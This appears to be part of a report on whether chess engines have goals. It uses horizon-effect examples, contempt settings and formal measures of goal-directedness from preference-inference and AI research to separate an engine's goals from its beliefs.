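To find out whether an engine is responding to the result or to something that usually goes with it, we can change one and leave the other alone. Timm Deeg did this when he altered Kubbel's 1922 study, in which a computer had found the winning knight sacrifice. The solution is

1.Nc6 Kxc6 2.Bf6 Kd5 3.d3 a2 4.c4+ Kc5 5.Kb7 a1=Q 6.Be7 mate.

From its first move alone, the computer looked like a strong player who had seen all this. Deeg's altered positions showed that it was only delaying the promotion of Black's a-pawn.

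Its change of move overnight also suggests that it had not found a forced mate, since a program that had would have kept to it. Friedel notes that today's engines find 1.Nc6 within a second or two and then go on to report mate. They play the same move because they have calculated that it wins.

Deeg's test shows what the computer had not seen, but it doesn't show that the computer wasn't trying to win. It may have been trying to win and believed only that the sacrifice would stop the pawn. The test distinguishes between two beliefs that could lead to the same move. Testing for a goal in the same way would require holding the engine's beliefs fixed, and its moves don't reveal those beliefs directly.

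### Belief or desire?

We could describe Berliner's program as seeking to win but lacking knowledge, because it searches only three plies ahead. We could also describe it as seeking to be ahead in material three plies from now and knowing everything that matters for that goal. Both descriptions predict the same pawn push. The second fits Berliner's own diagnosis that whatever the evaluation cannot detect does not exist for the program.

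A deeper search doesn't show which explanation is right. At five plies the program gives up the bishop immediately, either because it has more information or because its goal now concerns a later moment.

A lower draw score, by contrast, looks like a change in what the engine wants. If a draw is worth *d* points instead of half a point, the engine ranks its moves by

P(win) + *d* × P(draw).

Now imagine an engine that values a draw at half a point as usual but wrongly expects some of its draws to turn into losses. If this fraction is 1 − 2*d*, its estimated probability of a draw is 2*d* × P(draw), and it ranks its moves by

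P(win) + ½ × 2*d* × P(draw) = P(win) + *d* × P(draw).

The two formulas are identical. Suppose that *d* is 0.35, and the engine can either repeat moves or play on with a 20% chance of a win, 50% of a draw and 30% of a loss:

| | Repeat moves | Play on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engine | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Dislikes draws (a draw is worth 0.35) | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Expects 30% of its draws to become losses | 0.35 | 0.375 |

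The engine that dislikes draws and the pessimistic one both play on, and they would make the same choice in every other position too, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from any number of games. The observer would probably reject the pessimistic version because an engine that knows the rules can't believe that a completed repetition might still become a loss. That assumption is sensible, but the observer can't get it from the moves.

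Lc0's later form of contempt adjusts the estimated result for a weaker opponent. It can also make the engine avoid draws, so it looks the same as a lower draw score in many positions, but not all. The earlier discussion of Lc0's loss to Cheese compared a sound move, with win, draw and loss chances of 20%, 60% and 20%, to an unsound sacrifice with chances of 10%, 20% and 70%. Strong contempt made the engine choose the sacrifice. If a draw is worth *d*, the sound move scores 0.2 + 0.6*d* and the sacrifice 0.1 + 0.2*d*, so the sound move is better even if a draw is worth nothing.

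A dislike of draws therefore can't explain a sacrifice like this unless the engine rates a draw below a loss. An engine's moves can rule out a desire if we specify it precisely enough. But somebody could still propose a different one, such as a liking for positions where the result is uncertain, and adjust it until it fits the moves.

### Any goal fits any moves

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is always possible. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people value by watching what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which specifies what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, which specifies the agent's action in every situation:

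policy = *p*(*R*).

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. More observation doesn't help, since this is true even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They show that some of the simplest explanations are useless ones. For an engine, these would be:

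- It wants nothing and just plays the moves it plays.
- It wants to play exactly the moves it plays.
- It wants to avoid exactly those moves and always does the opposite of what it wants.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged. A Stockfish that tried to lose, but always chose the worst move for losing, would play exactly like the real one. This reversed account is barely longer than the original, so simplicity gives us hardly any reason to prefer one to the other.

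Part of their argument applies less well to engines. They argue that any reasonable account of a person must be complicated, because human biases vary with the situation and between people. A reasonable account of Berliner's program is short because it needs little more than the piece values, the search depth and the rule for captures. But the reversed account is equally short, so the problem remains.

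Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer cannot infer an agent's goals without assumptions about rationality or goals that observation alone cannot justify. One popular assumption, that agents mostly choose well and make mistakes at random, would mislead an observer of the horizon effect. In one of Friedel's tests, programs let a bishop capture six pawns in a row. If a program made such a mistake at random on 5% of its moves, six in a row would happen about once in 64 million attempts, so the observer would conclude that the program's goal was to lose its pawns.

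*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), summarising earlier work, lists stronger conditions under which behaviour can identify a goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new situations, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally in all of them. An engine meets the first two conditions better than almost anything else, because anyone can set up a position and ask for a move, but it does not play optimally in the positions this report examines.

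### What the code adds

We can inspect an engine directly, unlike a person. Stockfish's code is public, so we can read what score the search gives to a draw, where contempt enters the calculation and which number the search maximises. This rules out many explanations that fit the moves, such as the idea that Stockfish has stored a move for every position.

The code also gives some support to the winning hypothesis. Engines score checkmate above any material advantage, so an engine will give up its queen for a mate it has found. This makes more sense if the static evaluation is an estimate of the result, which the search replaces with the exact result wherever it can. If material were the goal, checkmate would have to be a separate goal that always came first. The evaluation is even more clearly an estimate of the result in modern engines, whose scores correspond to probabilities of winning.

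The code for contempt suggests a simple rule for telling an engine's goal from its beliefs. Changing the value of an actual result changes the goal, while changing an estimate changes the beliefs. By this rule, Stockfish's 2012 penalty for draws changed its goal, while its 2017 bonus for its own side and Lc0's adjustment for ratings changed the engines' beliefs.

But a penalty for draws leads to the same moves as an equal bonus for every other result. Oddly, under the rule, a programmer who replaced one with the other would turn a desire into a belief.

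Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that internal differences can matter to whether a system is intelligent, even if they never affect what it does or would do. Some defenders of functionalism, a theory that defines mental states by their role in a system, disagree. If Block's view also holds for goals, the penalty and the bonus could be different states even though no game would ever reveal it. Otherwise, the distinction might mean nothing in such a case.

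Access to the code also helps less when a neural network evaluates positions. We can read how the search uses the network's output, but the network consists of unlabeled numbers. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These programs did no better than chance.

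Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This goes beyond their evidence, since a better method of reading the weights might have found the goals, as they partly acknowledge. A goal is also easier to look for in an engine, because its search is ordinary code that compares numbers and picks the largest.

### Measuring how goal-directed an engine is

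*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. The formula measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming perfect play, the paper takes the most random behaviour that achieves each level of skill, then uses the level that best predicts the actual choices. The measure is the average gain in the logarithm of the predicted probability.

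In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it always goes to the cheese, the measure is ln 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, the measure is 0.19, and if it chooses at random, the measure is zero.

The same numbers apply to an engine that has to choose between two moves, only one of which wins. Suppose we test it on ten such positions and it always plays the move with the higher score:

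| Winning moves played | Directed at winning | Directed at its own score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row follows from the definition, although it looks wrong. An engine that always plays the losing move is as predictable as one that always wins, so it counts as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest adding a minus sign when a system does worse than chance. With that change, an old chess computer would appear to be trying to lose if we tested it on a collection of horizon traps, but trying to win if we tested it on a random sample of its games. The measure therefore depends heavily on which positions we test.

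The constant 0.69 in the last column is also easy to get, since a program that numbered its moves alphabetically and always played the highest number would get the same value for its own numbering. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any predictable system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and recommend measuring goal-directedness towards something outside the system. For an engine, this could be the material on the board several moves later.

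Even then, the measure tends to favour nearer goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action affects a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. In chess, a move affects the result only through the position it produces, provided that the position includes the history needed for the draw rules and the opponent responds only to that position. So some goal defined by the next position will always predict the engine's move at least as well as the goal of winning. The theorem doesn't apply to material alone, because a move can change the result without changing the material, for instance by closing a fortress.

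The measure also falls when the goal is easy to achieve. If 30 of 35 legal moves win and the engine plays one of them, the measure for winning is only ln(35/30), or 0.15. If only one move wins and the engine finds it, the measure is ln 35, or 3.56. An engine that is a queen ahead therefore scores low on the measure for winning, although it wins every time. A narrower goal, such as winning as much material as possible, would predict its moves better.

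This is an example of what Rajcic and Søgaard call the problem of granularity. They ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. An engine that prefers +10 to +5 behaves like a player who cares about the margin, even though both positions are almost certainly won.

The measure fails inside a fortress. No move by the stronger side can win against a perfect defender, so all its moves are equally poor predictors of the result. The measure for winning is therefore zero, even though the engine still searches and compares scores as usual.

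*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a different formula, the intention quotient. It compares the probability *P* that the agent achieves the goal with the best and worst probabilities it could have had:

(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

When White takes the offered queen against a perfect defender, *P* is 0. Declining it would have won, so *P*max is 1, and other moves also fail to win, so *P*min is 0. The quotient is therefore 0, so it gives no evidence that White was trying to win. Petrosian would also get 0 for this move. After the capture, all three probabilities are 0 and the quotient is undefined. *Towards Responsible AI* says there isn't enough evidence of intention when an agent's actions have little effect on the outcome.

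Newer methods are meant to allow for limited ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates a system's capabilities, calculates the best behaviour possible with them, and compares that with what the system does. If we count search depth and evaluation as capabilities, Berliner's program does as well as it can, and the method rates it as fully committed to winning. But the method then attributes every horizon error to limited ability, so it can no longer distinguish an engine that seeks to win from one that seeks a high score.

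Rajcic and Søgaard also object that such measures usually treat an agent as acting alone in a fixed environment. Chess players respond to each other, so we would have to choose an opponent before measuring an engine's goal-directedness. LeelaKnightOdds would seem well directed at its expected score against a human amateur and badly directed against full-strength Stockfish, although it runs the same program in both games. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the model used to study it. Dennett had said much the same about his chess computer.

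### The developers' goal and the training target

Dennett also gives a reason to ascribe a goal without looking at individual moves. He argues that if natural selection has shaped the creatures on a distant planet, we can expect them to behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce. A similar process has shaped Stockfish. Its developers mostly keep changes that win more points in test games, so they select for winning even though the search only maximises a score.

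This kind of selection should remove errors that often lose points and leave those that rarely do. Roughly as expected, engines now solve the horizon traps of 1983 at once, while Stockfish 15 still misjudged many fortresses. But faster computers account for much of the improvement, so selection isn't the only possible explanation.

The developers have selected for other goals besides winning. In 2018 they raised the default contempt partly to make middlegames more interesting, and in 2022 they accepted a formula that was better for analysis but made the engine no stronger. The engine therefore reflects several goals, and someone who studied only its match results would miss some of them.

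Lc0's training and search have different targets. Part of the training adjusts the network so that its win, draw and loss estimates match the results of games more closely. Correctly predicting a loss counts for as much as correctly predicting a win, so this part rewards accuracy and favors neither side. The preference for winning enters when the search uses those estimates to choose a move.

Searle's remark that Kasparov was really playing against a team of programmers implies that the goal belongs to the developers. Their goals explain why the engine exists and why checkmate has the highest score, but they are a poor guide to individual moves. No developer wanted a program to give up a pawn and a rook for a bishop to delay losing another bishop. The developers' goals are a better guide to the next version. Stockfish's developers gave up on contempt in 2021, but a copy of the July 2020 version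 with its default settings still avoids draws.
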